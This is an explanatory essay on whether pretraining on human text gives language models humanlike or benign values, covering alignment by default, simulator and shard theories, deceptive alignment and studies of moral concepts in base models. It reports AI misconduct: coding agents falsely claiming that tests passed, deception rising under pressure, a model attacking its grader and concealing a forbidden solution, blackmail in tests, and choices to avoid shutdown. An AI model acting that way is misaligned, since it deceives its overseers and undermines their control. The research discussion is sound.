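# Whether pretraining on human text gives language models humanlike values by default

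## What the claim says and what would test it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies turn such programs into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, give advice and increasingly carry out work by themselves. People wrote most of the training text, and they wrote about things they cared about, so some researchers expected that learning to predict it would give a model roughly human and roughly benign values. The strong form of that expectation, called alignment by default, is that ordinary training, without special alignment methods, produces systems that pursue human values. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued for a version of it on the grounds that very different learners tend to form the same concepts.

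The claim must be made more precise before anyone can test it. A model goes through several kinds of training, and only the first consists mainly of predicting human text. A model can "have" a value such as honesty in a weak or a demanding sense. People also hold many values that nobody would want in a powerful machine.

### How developers make a language model

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the model a stretch of them. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token which did come next becomes a little more probable. Written out, pretraining tries to make this sum small:

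L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and x_t for the token at position t. The sum is larger when the model gives a low probability to what the writer wrote. No term in it measures whether the text is morally good or bad, so a token in a letter of condolence counts the same as a token in a fraudulent investment pitch.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably converse. It may answer a question, or it may add more questions, as if the first came from an exam paper.

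Post-training covers everything developers do after pretraining to turn the base model into an assistant. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order. First, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, making those responses more probable. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a separate reward model to score answers as those people would. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers while keeping it close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a reward model, directly raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question and trains the model towards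 those that score better than the rest. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with SFT and DPO.

The training stages differ greatly in size. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives a full recipe for a small model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model first trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better text. SFT on 2.15 million conversations added only about 4 billion tokens, under one percent of the earlier total, and DPO used 270,000 pairs of answers. The recipe leaves out further stages that frontier laboratories add, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

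### Four ways of having a value

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer, gives a good definition of honesty when a user asks for one. Asked whether honesty matters at work, it praises honesty warmly, and in a questionnaire it chooses telling a client an unwelcome truth over telling a comfortable lie. That afternoon one of its tests fails, and it tells the programmer that all tests passed.

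The last step happens in practice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of what the agents had done. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents conceded after users disputed them, 21 misreported the outcome of a check. In one, the agent cut a code checker's output down to a line listing 236 files checked and no fixes applied, then announced "All clean." The line showed only that the checker had run, and a later check found a formatting error. Such records can show that a claim lacked support, but not that the agent was trying to mislead anyone.

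*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) notes that researchers typically infer a model's values from its behaviour. Whether they conclude that a model values honesty, for example, therefore depends on which behaviour they look at.

In the weakest sense of the claim, the model *represents* honesty, meaning that something in its internal activity tracks whether the conduct in a text is honest. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a linear boundary through the internal activity of each of seven base models could pick out language that people had labelled by moral foundation, a psychology term for broad moral concerns such as care and fairness. The boundary worked in all 35 combinations of model and foundation, though the reported threshold was modest (above 0.55 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5). Representing honesty does not imply valuing it, since swindlers and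 crime novelists also need a clear concept of honesty.

A model *expresses* a value when its answers take that value's side. Bhatia and colleagues give this sense an exact definition. For a topic T, such as immigration, they put a set of questions x to the model, collect its answers y, and have a second model estimate the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The model's value on the topic is the average:

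v(T) = E[ p(s | x, y, T) ], for s = support, neutral, oppose

A "value" here is three numbers that add up to one, and a model counts as pro-immigration if its number for support is high. The agent's praise of honesty is likewise evidence about what it writes when a user raises the subject.

To choose *consistently* by a value such as honesty, a model must favour it across many decisions, regardless of the wording or the order of the options. One questionnaire answer cannot establish that. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that models endorsed on a standard questionnaire with their decisions in written scenarios, and found an average correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation for people was 0.41, so a gap between professed and practised values is itself humanlike. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tests the same distinction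 by having a model rate which of ten basic values it would encourage when advising a user, then write the advice twice, once immediately and once after written reasoning.

Last, a model may *act* honestly even when honesty has a downside and nobody may be checking. Questionnaires are a poor guide to this. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves poorly predicted their behaviour, even in scenarios based on the questionnaire's statements. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that deception rose in all nine frontier models tested when pressure, incentives, gaps in oversight or conflicting goals were added to otherwise identical tasks.

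Alignment by default is a claim about how models act. Finding that a base model represents honesty removes one possible obstacle to alignment, since a system could hardly pursue a value it did not represent, but it does not change how likely an agent is to report test results falsely.

### Humanlike values and benign values

Humanlike values are values within the range that people hold, good or bad. Benign values are those that most people would accept in a powerful system. Training on human text is a much better argument that a model's values will be humanlike than that they will be benign, because the text contains cruelty, partisanship and fraud as well as kindness, and a good predictor has to model all of it.

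The false test report shows how humanlike values differ from benign ones. Employees also hide failures from their managers, and Xu and colleagues took their list of conditions from theories of human fraud, which emphasize the situation a person is in. If a model misreports a failed test for the reasons a worried employee would, that is evidence for humanlike values and against benign ones. A model could also have benign values that aren't humanlike. An assistant with no pride, no fear of dismissal and no interest in its own survival would be unlike any person, and safer for that reason.

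What counts as humanlike also depends on whose writing a model learns from. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They warn that it reflects the culture and values of those texts and can produce offensive output. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had 240 people talk with either this model or GPT-5.5 and guess its answers to contested moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job when her husband can support the household. Beforehand, both groups believed that people a century ago cared more about being kind and honest than people do today. After the conversations, the rating of people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale among those who talked with the 1930 model, and from 5.54 to 5.39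 among those who talked with GPT-5.5. A model can therefore have a human outlook and still give modern readers a worse opinion of the people it learned from. The ratings measure participants' impressions, and the researchers deliberately chose contested questions, so the results don't show how much the two models differ in general.

### The attribution problem

Nearly every model that people use has gone through post-training. Its values may come from the pretraining text, the example conversations used in post-training, the people who compared answers, or some interaction of these, and a test of the finished model cannot show which.

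An experiment by Liu and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They applied SFT to one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, using eleven different collections of answers to opinion surveys. The share of answers matching the Democratic rather than the Republican majority ranged from 0% to 100% across the collections. The resulting models' agreement with the Democratic side ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, even though all eleven had the same pretraining. The researchers trained the models on paraphrases of the questions they later asked, which is more targeted than ordinary post-training. Still, anyone who surveyed one of these models without knowing about its SFT, and attributed the result to "human text", would be wrong.

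A change in a model's values during post-training does not prove that the new values originated there. If persona accounts are right, post-training largely selects a character that the base model could already reproduce.

One remedy is to compare base models with the finished models built from them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) did this with reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words related to agency, meaning self-assertion and achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to communion, meaning care and connection. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models assigned to words. The difference therefore existed before post-training, though the finding doesn't link it to any particular body of text.

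However, base models are hard to test with questionnaires. Liu and colleagues had to begin every training path with SFT because a model must first learn to put an option number where the answer goes. Tice and colleagues mixed a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions into the later part of base training for a similar reason. A raw base model's questionnaire score may reflect confusion about the format, but teaching the model the format alters it before the test.

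Swapping the later training between models helps separate its effects from those of pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, repeating each combination three times to see how much chance contributed. Every version was scored on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Versions that shared their pretraining resembled each other more than versions that shared their instruction data. This is good evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect on cognitive biases, but the study didn't test whether the same is true of values. The two models also differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, so architecture may explain some of the resemblance.

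The most direct test changes the pretraining text and keeps everything afterwards the same. Tice and colleagues trained four models to do this. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about one percent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems misbehaving in one model's data and behaving well in the other's. The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown.

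| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, base model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Discussion of AI mostly removed | 31% |
| Added documents about AIs misbehaving | 51% |
| Added documents about AIs behaving well | 9% |

After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. The added documents therefore made a difference that lasted through post-training. It is less clear what this implies for human text in general, because the documents were about AI systems, and a model may learn how AIs behave without absorbing much from how people behave. Each condition also rests on a single training run, which took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

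Historical models change nearly all of the text at once. Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of their 1930 model on web data. According to the developers' model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the twin is meant for controlled comparisons and has the same architecture and training compute. The two models' training texts still differ in more than date, because the old text contains scanning errors and covers different subjects. Post-training then makes the comparison less clear. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge their model's answers, and concede that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically. An earlier version answered in listicles after this training. To guard against this kind of influence, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, limited the training answers to words from the historical source passage and a short list of function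 words.

Some popular kinds of evidence cannot settle the question, however large the sample. Surveys of finished assistants measure the result of the whole training process, not of pretraining alone. Agreement among assistants from different companies is not independent confirmation that human text leads to certain values because, as Levine and colleagues point out, nearly all modern models descend from the web, either directly or through text that other models produced. A model's account of where its values came from is itself a product of its training. Studies that vary only post-training, including those by Liu and by Bhatia and colleagues, show how far values can move but not where they would otherwise have been. Bhatia and colleagues explicitly set pretraining aside.

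The evidence on where models' values come from and the evidence on how models act also come from different models. Tice and colleagues could only ask their models to choose between two written options, because models of that size cannot carry out long tasks with tools. Yang and colleagues checked reports from agents that can do such tasks, but nobody has trained versions of those agents that differ only in their training text.

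## Why predicting human text might, or might not, produce human values

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, put the chance of alignment by default at about 10%. He never thought pretraining was sufficient, and most of his doubt concerned what happens after it.

### From prediction to a concept of human values

Any model that predicts the human world well enough contains human values somewhere within it, but Wentworth writes that "predictive power alone is not sufficient" to define them. For example, a model that tracked every molecule in a group of people could predict anything they would do, including what they do because of their values, so those values must be somewhere in the model. An engineer still couldn't make them a machine's goal using the model alone, because nothing in a list of molecules marks where the values are. The engineer would also need what Wentworth calls the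 values' embedding, which picks them out of the model.

Actual neural networks are more convenient than the molecule model. Networks that learned only by prediction often represent the concept "tree" in a simple way, as the activity of one neuron or one direction in the activity of several, and this holds across a range of designs and training data. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises whatever about a thing matters at a distance from it. The exact positions of the molecules in a trunk make no difference that an observer across the field could use, because the jostling of the air in between wipes out the signal. The presence of the tree does make such a difference. If X stands for the complete state of the tree and Y for something far away, a good summary S(X) satisfies

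p(Y | X) ≈ p(Y | S(X))

Someone who knows the summary can then predict Y about as well as someone who knows every molecule. The abstraction is natural if roughly the same summary works for many choices of Y. Storing summaries lets a network with limited capacity predict distant things without storing every detail, so networks built differently should learn similar summaries.

Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems that learn by prediction, including neural networks, would contain a simple embedding of human values. He based this estimate on a comparison with trees. Human values may seem unlikely to have a simple embedding because evolution assembled them piecemeal, but he answers that it assembled trees piecemeal too. He expects the concept of a person to include values much as the concept of a tree includes a branching pattern.

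He later added that nearly everyone he had talked to about the post missed the distinction between human values and the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He is fairly confident that those things are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values themselves, which vary across cultures far more than the idea of a tree does. This is a little hard to reconcile with the 70%, though his argument could still hold if values are simple to describe once a model has concepts for the things they concern. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the post, said that a model that has learned about people from plentiful observations should need fewer labelled examples to learn what they value, though it would still need some.

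Some people doubt that an AI would even share human concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth compares his expectations with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks AI is likely to kill everyone. A commenter on that essay grants that an AI's concepts may correspond to human ones for the purely predictive aspects of the natural world. That clearly covers trees, but it may not cover fairness and cruelty, because people use those words to judge as well as to predict.

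### The window for human feedback

In Wentworth's scenario, post-training connects the model's concept of human values to its choices. But the data developers collect are only a proxy for what people want. They record which answers raters approved, and raters get tired, miss errors and enjoy flattery. A model that fits these data too closely learns to pursue raters' approval instead of what people want.

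Wentworth hoped that if a model already has a compact concept of human values, and that concept accounts for most of the ratings, training might simply strengthen the concept's influence on the model's answers. Noise in the ratings helps by hiding the consistent differences between what raters approve of and what people value. The feedback must therefore be good enough to single out human values among the model's concepts, but too poor to reveal how developers collected it. He calls this range of feedback quality a window and acknowledges that it may not exist.

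Suppose raters score medical advice. They usually prefer accurate advice, but they forgive a mistake if the answer sounds confident. After a few hundred noisy scores, "give accurate advice" explains the data as well as anything. After many more, the forgiven mistakes form a pattern, and "write what these raters approve" fits better. A simplified calculation, which is not Wentworth's own, locates the changeover. Say that a detailed model of the raters takes C more bits to describe than the concept of accurate advice, and that it saves g bits on average in predicting each score. It becomes the better explanation once the number of scores N is large enough that

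N × g > C

If C is 10,000 bits and g is 0.05 bits, that happens after 200,000 scores. Nobody knows the real figures, but Tice and colleagues trained even their small model on 270,000 pairs of answers. Pretraining on human text may also make C small. The text is full of people's reactions to advice, so a model that predicts it well will already have concepts of what various groups praise, alongside any concept of what is good for them.

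Wentworth expected most training objectives to fail. He thought people might find a workable one by trial and error, keeping the systems that seemed to do what they wanted. But this also selects for systems that only appear to do so, and he thought deception was the main way the approach would fail, including unintended deception, where training simply favours a system that looks right. Given a simple embedding of human values, he put the chance of success at 10–20%. Multiplying by the 70% chance of such an embedding gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate. That estimate was for the short term. He suggested perhaps half of it for the long term, because the aligned system would have to help design its successors and nobody could be sure it was aligned.

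*Wentworth's scheme of alignment by default is not the only scheme* is more hopeful because it requires only partial alignment from pretraining. Training on human data might provide that, and developers could then strengthen it with protections that don't depend on a system having exactly the right values, such as confining it or limiting its side effects.

### What a text predictor would come to value

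Wentworth's argument is mostly about what a predictor knows. Shard theory and simulator theory, both from 2022, are more directly about what it would value.

Shard theory, by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, treats human values as learned influences on decisions, each of which switches on in particular contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. These thoughts become a "shard" that pushes the person towards friendship in similar situations. The host of AXRP (2023), an AI alignment podcast, introduced Pope's theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

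The theory is less informative about pretraining. *Shard Theory*, an overview written with feedback from Pope and Turner, describes it as a research programme on how reinforcement schedules shape the values of systems that learn from reward. Pretraining has no equivalent of the friend's smile, because it adjusts the model only to reduce prediction errors. If the theory applies to pretraining at all, it suggests that a base model will have many context-dependent prediction habits and no particular attachment to friendship. Values in the theory's sense would form when developers began to reward actions, and they would probably be uneven across contexts. For example, a coding agent could become reliably honest in conversation, where raters rewarded honesty, but still report success after a failed test, because reports of success had earned reward in programming tasks.

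The pseudonymous writer janus published *Simulators* in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. In Scott Alexander's account on his blog Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that language models such as GPT are simulators, whereas earlier writers on AI risk had imagined an agent that pursues its own goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. The essay compares these models to the laws of physics, which govern kind people, cruel people and rocks alike without having the goals of any of them. A text predictor likewise produces characters whose values depend on the text so far. The continuation will tend to express a nurse's values if the prompt opens like a nurse's diary, and a fraudster's if it opens like a fraudulent investment pitch.

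On this account, a base model has no settled values, although it can produce characters that have them. A dependable assistant would be one such character, and post-training has made it the one the model usually produces. The comparison with physics doesn't show how reliably post-training can keep a model in that character. That reliability matters a great deal for safety because the model can still produce the fraudster.

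### Playing a person without being like one

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting people accurately, which does not require resembling them. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a writer can take more ability than writing. His example is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer could choose the primes and multiply them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first, so to predict the primes it must factor the product, which is extremely hard when the primes are large.

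Yudkowsky then imagines an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his mistakes. She can play him, mistakes included, without being prone to them herself. Yudkowsky argues that predicting a person is a different and harder task than being one, and concludes that it would be surprising if language models ended up thinking the way people do.

The post is mainly a reply to people who believed that a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the people who wrote the text, and it contains little about values. But the actress analogy is also a problem for alignment by default. If she can play a clumsy man without being clumsy, she can also play a kind man without sharing his kindness, and an audience that sees only the performance can't tell whether she is kind.

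Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, agreed in a reply that GPT is a predictor and that people should expect it to think in very unhuman ways. He also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would write, or by predicting the steps of a person's reasoning. The training objective alone does not settle this. His test is to ask a model for the outcome of a news story, then ask it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the same story. If the second method gives better answers, the model is getting some of its ability from copying human steps of thought. He expected the second method to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically important tasks, and to stop mattering only for systems far more capable than those that would first transform the world. A model that reasons through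 human steps may also pick up human scruples, since people's reasoning about what to do is full of them, but it may equally pick up people's excuses.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected to reasoning from a perfect predictor. Real models have limited resources and must use them where they reduce prediction error most. Some human errors are systematic, and reproducing the process that causes them is often the most efficient way to predict them. Others are random, and trying to predict them would waste resources. Limited predictors might therefore converge on human ways of thinking in some respects and on quite alien shortcuts in others. Kulveit's account seems better. Yudkowsky shows that prediction doesn't guarantee a humanlike mind, but his examples depend on a level of accuracy that no model approaches, so they are weak evidence about the minds that training produces in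 practice.

A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought that by 2024 the question no longer mattered in practice, because developers had stopped training models only to predict human text. But the additional training still starts from the pretrained model.

### Using a knowledge of values to win approval

A model could use a good concept of human values to deceive people. In deceptive alignment, a model pursues some other goal but behaves well during training, because it has worked out that it is being trained and that good behaviour will protect that goal. Such a model needs to know what people value to predict what they will approve of. If models learn this concept early through natural abstraction, as Wentworth expects, both alignment and deception become easier. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that deceptive alignment is the default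 outcome and the source of most of the existential risk from AI.

The main reply, which Wheaton makes in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, is that pretraining works against long-term goals. A model can gain from deceiving its trainers only if it cares about what happens after training. During pretraining, the next token comes from the document regardless of what the model predicted, so the model can't improve its later results by doing worse now. A slightly longer-term goal would compete with accurate prediction without making deception worthwhile, so training should remove it.

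Wheaton's argument is strong for pretraining but weaker for the systems that companies release. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards actions whose benefits come later. If a model already understands human values and its own situation well by then, the outcome depends on which of its dispositions that training strengthens. The argument gives good reason to think pretraining is unlikely to produce a schemer, but it can't rule out that later training will.

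### Whether human values are a good target

Even if a model learns the concept of human values and training makes it act on that concept, those values may not be definite enough to guide a powerful system indefinitely. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised Wentworth's post for his newsletter, raised this doubt, though he agreed that networks should learn a lot about what people care about. Moral philosophers disagree widely, especially about unusual cases, and people's values change with their circumstances. A system that optimised today's values would probably diverge from what people value as the world changed. Shah was more optimistic about training a system to be helpful, or to do what people would want on reflection, and he thought helpfulness might be a natural abstraction too.

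Another reviewer of *Alignment By Default* distinguished two meanings of "human values". The first is what an ideal philosopher would endorse after long reflection. The reviewer could see ten examples of this and not recognise it, so it is hardly a concept that every learner forms. The second is what people ordinarily mean by the phrase. A language model certainly learns this, whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. But ordinary usage is contradictory and full of moral display, and the reviewer would not want to live with an AI that maximised human values in the sense used in the average YouTube video.

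Helpfulness avoids some of this because it leaves the content to people, who can change their minds. But a helpful system still needs a way to decide whom to help and what to do when a user asks for something harmful, so developers still need to build in some of their own moral judgements, although fewer than they otherwise would.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, argued in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that people are kind because of particular features of how evolution built them, and that an AI that learns by another process could learn to seem nice without those features. Shard theory offers a partial reply. It traces values to learning within a lifetime, which resembles AI training more than evolution does, but genes also influence what people find rewarding. A language model also doesn't have to evolve kindness from scratch, because it learns from the writing of people who are already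 kind. But like the actress who has studied kind people closely, it may or may not have become kind itself.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares make the pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that anything like current techniques will give an AI a complicated set of strange drives, which persist because they happened to produce rewarded behaviour in training. In their view, an AI with enough power would bring about the world it most wants, and that world would not include people. Good behaviour during training gives them little reassurance, because many different drives could produce it.

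Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, an essay of April 2026, goes further than Wentworth toward the view that predicting human text produces human values. It accepts, as a matter of logic, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. But it denies that the thesis is a good guide to systems whose competence comes from human language. It argues that a model can't predict conversation well unless it has learned that a promise binds the speaker, that an accusation calls for a response, and that an excuse accepts a standard while explaining a failure to meet it. Pretraining therefore leaves a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as reasonable. Post-training selects from this prior instead of building values from nothing.

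The essay describes models as inheriting "all of us" and does not claim that the prior is benign. It discusses Mythos, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026. In one test, Mythos tried to attack the grader that had rejected its work. In rare cases, it found an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. Cosmos Institute sees this as the conduct of a desperate professional. But a system trained to get high scores might attack a grader even if it had never read about desperate people, so the resemblance alone can't show that pretraining was responsible. Anthropic's experiments on the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 provide better evidence. Strengthening a pattern linked to desperation made the model use blackmail more often in a test, and Anthropic thinks the model largely inherited such patterns from its training data.

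The essay concedes that being able to play saints and villains equally well doesn't make an actor a saint, but replies that a model with this range has internalised the structure that makes post-training work. That is a good argument that post-training will be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. It doesn't show that the model will still behave well when nobody is watching, which they deny. The essay ends by claiming only "a weak normative prior sharpened by post-training", a position much closer to Wentworth's than its opening suggests.

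Cosmos Institute lists results that would refute its view, which is unusual in this debate. One is that base models tend no more towards human behaviour under some prompts than under others. This test is too easy to pass, because Yudkowsky's predictor would also pass it. Another is that post-training could align a system that had never learned from anything human as readily as it aligns a language model. That test would distinguish between the views, but only if someone could build a comparably capable system without human text, demonstrations or ratings. The essay's claim about size is more practical to test. If pretraining contributes to alignment, larger models should be better aligned than developers' explicit alignment work explains.

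### What each view predicts

Few of these writers proposed tests of their own, so most of the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| View | What researchers should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| Natural abstraction (Wentworth) | Base models of different designs represent the things people value in simple and similar ways. A modest amount of feedback brings out broadly good behaviour, and much larger amounts teach models to exploit their raters. |
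| Normative prior (Cosmos Institute) | Base models lean towards ordinary human norms unless a prompt steers them elsewhere. Larger ones need less post-training, and failures look like those of people under pressure. |
| Simulators (janus) | A base model's expressed values change with the character that the prompt sets up. Post-training makes one character usual, but others remain within reach. |
| Shards (Pope and Turner) | Models with the same pretraining but different rewards develop different values, and one model may follow a value in some contexts and ignore it in others. |
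| Predictors with alien drives (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Models give humanlike answers in familiar situations. Their conduct departs from human values in unfamiliar ones, in ways that no human motive explains. |
| Deceptive alignment (Hubinger) | Capable models behave better when they have reason to think they are in training or under test than when they don't. |
| Helpfulness as the easier target (Shah) | Models extend helpfulness to new situations more reliably than they extend any particular set of moral views. |

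## What base models contain before any further training

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* comes closest to directly testing what Wentworth's view predicts about base models. It covers the base and post-trained versions of seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: two sizes of Llama 3.1, one Mistral model and four Qwen models.

### Moral concepts in a model's internal activity

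The study takes its list of concepts from moral foundations theory, which divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers built a linear probe to look for these concepts.

As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B there are 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each. The researchers gave every model about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, and about 200 more in which someone only breaches a convention. They recorded the numbers at the last token of each scenario and averaged them within each group. The difference between two averages is a direction. For care it is

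v = (mean activity on care scenarios) − (mean activity on convention scenarios)

Any new text that produces activity h then gets the score

s = (v · h) / |v|

The probe's score is high when the model's activity lies far along the care direction. The probe is too simple to determine what a text is about, so if its scores separate texts about care from other texts, the model's activity must already separate them.

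The researchers then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and that had not been used to make the directions. They compared, for example, the scores of posts about care with those of non-moral posts. A common measure for such a comparison is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen care post scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

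All 35 combinations of base model and foundation cleared the pass mark of 0.55, but a probe can do that while ranking nearly 45 of every 100 pairs incorrectly. Most combinations cleared it only narrowly. The best model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.661 across the five foundations. Authority was the easiest foundation to detect, with a median of 0.611 across the seven base models, and loyalty was the hardest, with 0.562. The distance between the two groups of posts ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations.

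Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because each comes from the layer that separated the posts best. The researchers excluded layers where the direction scored moral posts below non-moral ones. Averaged over the foundations, this happened in 33% of layers in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 25% in the 70-billion-parameter version. If a model stored a moral concept simply and robustly, the direction should not reverse so often.

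The test was hard, however. The researchers derived the directions from tidy single sentences, most of them written by GPT-5-mini, and tested them on rambling posts by real people. A probe fitted to Reddit posts would probably have scored higher, so the low scores are better evidence that this probe is weak than that the concepts are missing.

A more serious worry is that the probe may detect topics. The researchers checked that their scenarios did not differ much in length and that the moral ones were not uniformly more negative in tone, but a text about care also tends to mention children, illness and nursing. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the activity of some models into thousands of narrower features, then looked at which ones lay closest to each moral direction. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, features close to care responded to early childhood development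 and to safety policy, and two features close to sanctity responded to the religious education of Christian children. In a Qwen model, a feature close to authority responded to governments and national leaders. People moralise about these subjects, but a model could represent them without distinguishing good treatment of a child from bad.

The researchers report that the models' moral geometry aligns with human judgement, but their appendix gives reasons to doubt this. Moral foundations theory groups fairness with care, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. In 12 of the 14 models, which included both base and post-trained ones, fairness lay closer to authority than to care. Sanctity was separate from the other four foundations in 12 models, and loyalty and authority almost coincided in all 14. The researchers point out that the theory's grouping doesn't hold in every human culture either,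 so the mismatch doesn't show that the models' concepts are unhuman. It does suggest that the models have fewer than five distinct moral concepts. The same odd arrangement appears in models with different designs, which is relevant to Wentworth's argument, but all of these models learned from overlapping parts of the web, which could explain the similarity just as well.

The best evidence that the directions affect the model's answers comes from an experiment in which the researchers added a multiple of v to the model's activity while it answered a standard moral questionnaire, then measured how its ratings on the matching questions changed. In 68 of the 70 combinations of 14 models and five moral foundations, the ratings changed almost linearly with the amount added. For example, adding more of the care direction raised ratings for care, and subtracting it lowered them. Post-training made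 Llama-3.1-8B over three times as responsive and Mistral-7B about twenty times, but made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive. It also made the directions for all five foundations harder to detect in Qwen2.5-7B, and the care direction much easier to detect in Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were present before post-training in every case, which supports the researchers' conclusion that post-training rewires moral concepts that pretraining supplied.

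### Moral judgements without human labels

A model that represents the concept of care may still fail to predict what people think of leaving a sick friend alone. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested whether base models can make such judgements, and their results are much stronger than the probe's.

Because base models answer direct questions badly, researchers usually train them first on examples that people have labelled, but then a good score might reflect the labels. Alizadeh and colleagues used a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which needs no labels. It starts from a set of claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", each followed by the words "I think this Claim is" and a space for True or False. A few claims get labels at random. The method then picks a claim, shows the model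 the others with their current labels, and sees which label the model finds more probable. It keeps changing labels in this way to raise

Σ log p(label of claim i | claim i, all other labelled claims) − (penalty for contradictions)

The first part is high when each label is easy to predict from the others. The second prevents the method from, for example, marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The method sometimes accepts a change that lowers the total, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels. The researchers use people's answers only at the end, to check how many of the labels match.

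Nothing in this procedure refers to morality. Labels that marked every claim about animals as true would also be easy to predict. If the labels match human moral judgement, it is because approval and disapproval are the pattern the model most readily applies to these claims.

The models' judgements mostly matched people's. The first benchmark was a sample of 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdworker judgements on everyday situations. When simply asked, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than chance, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored about 75%. With ICM, all four base models tested scored at least 81%. They did better than the companies' own post-trained chat versions, even when the chat versions were shown many human-labelled examples.

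The second benchmark, ETHICS, tests several kinds of moral reasoning separately. These are some of its results for base models, before and after ICM:

| Kind of judgement | Model | Asked directly | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Common sense | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Duty and justice | Llama-3.1-8B | about 58% | about 80% |
| Comparing how pleasant two outcomes are | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
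| Comparing how pleasant two outcomes are | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |
| Comparing how pleasant two outcomes are | Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 82% |

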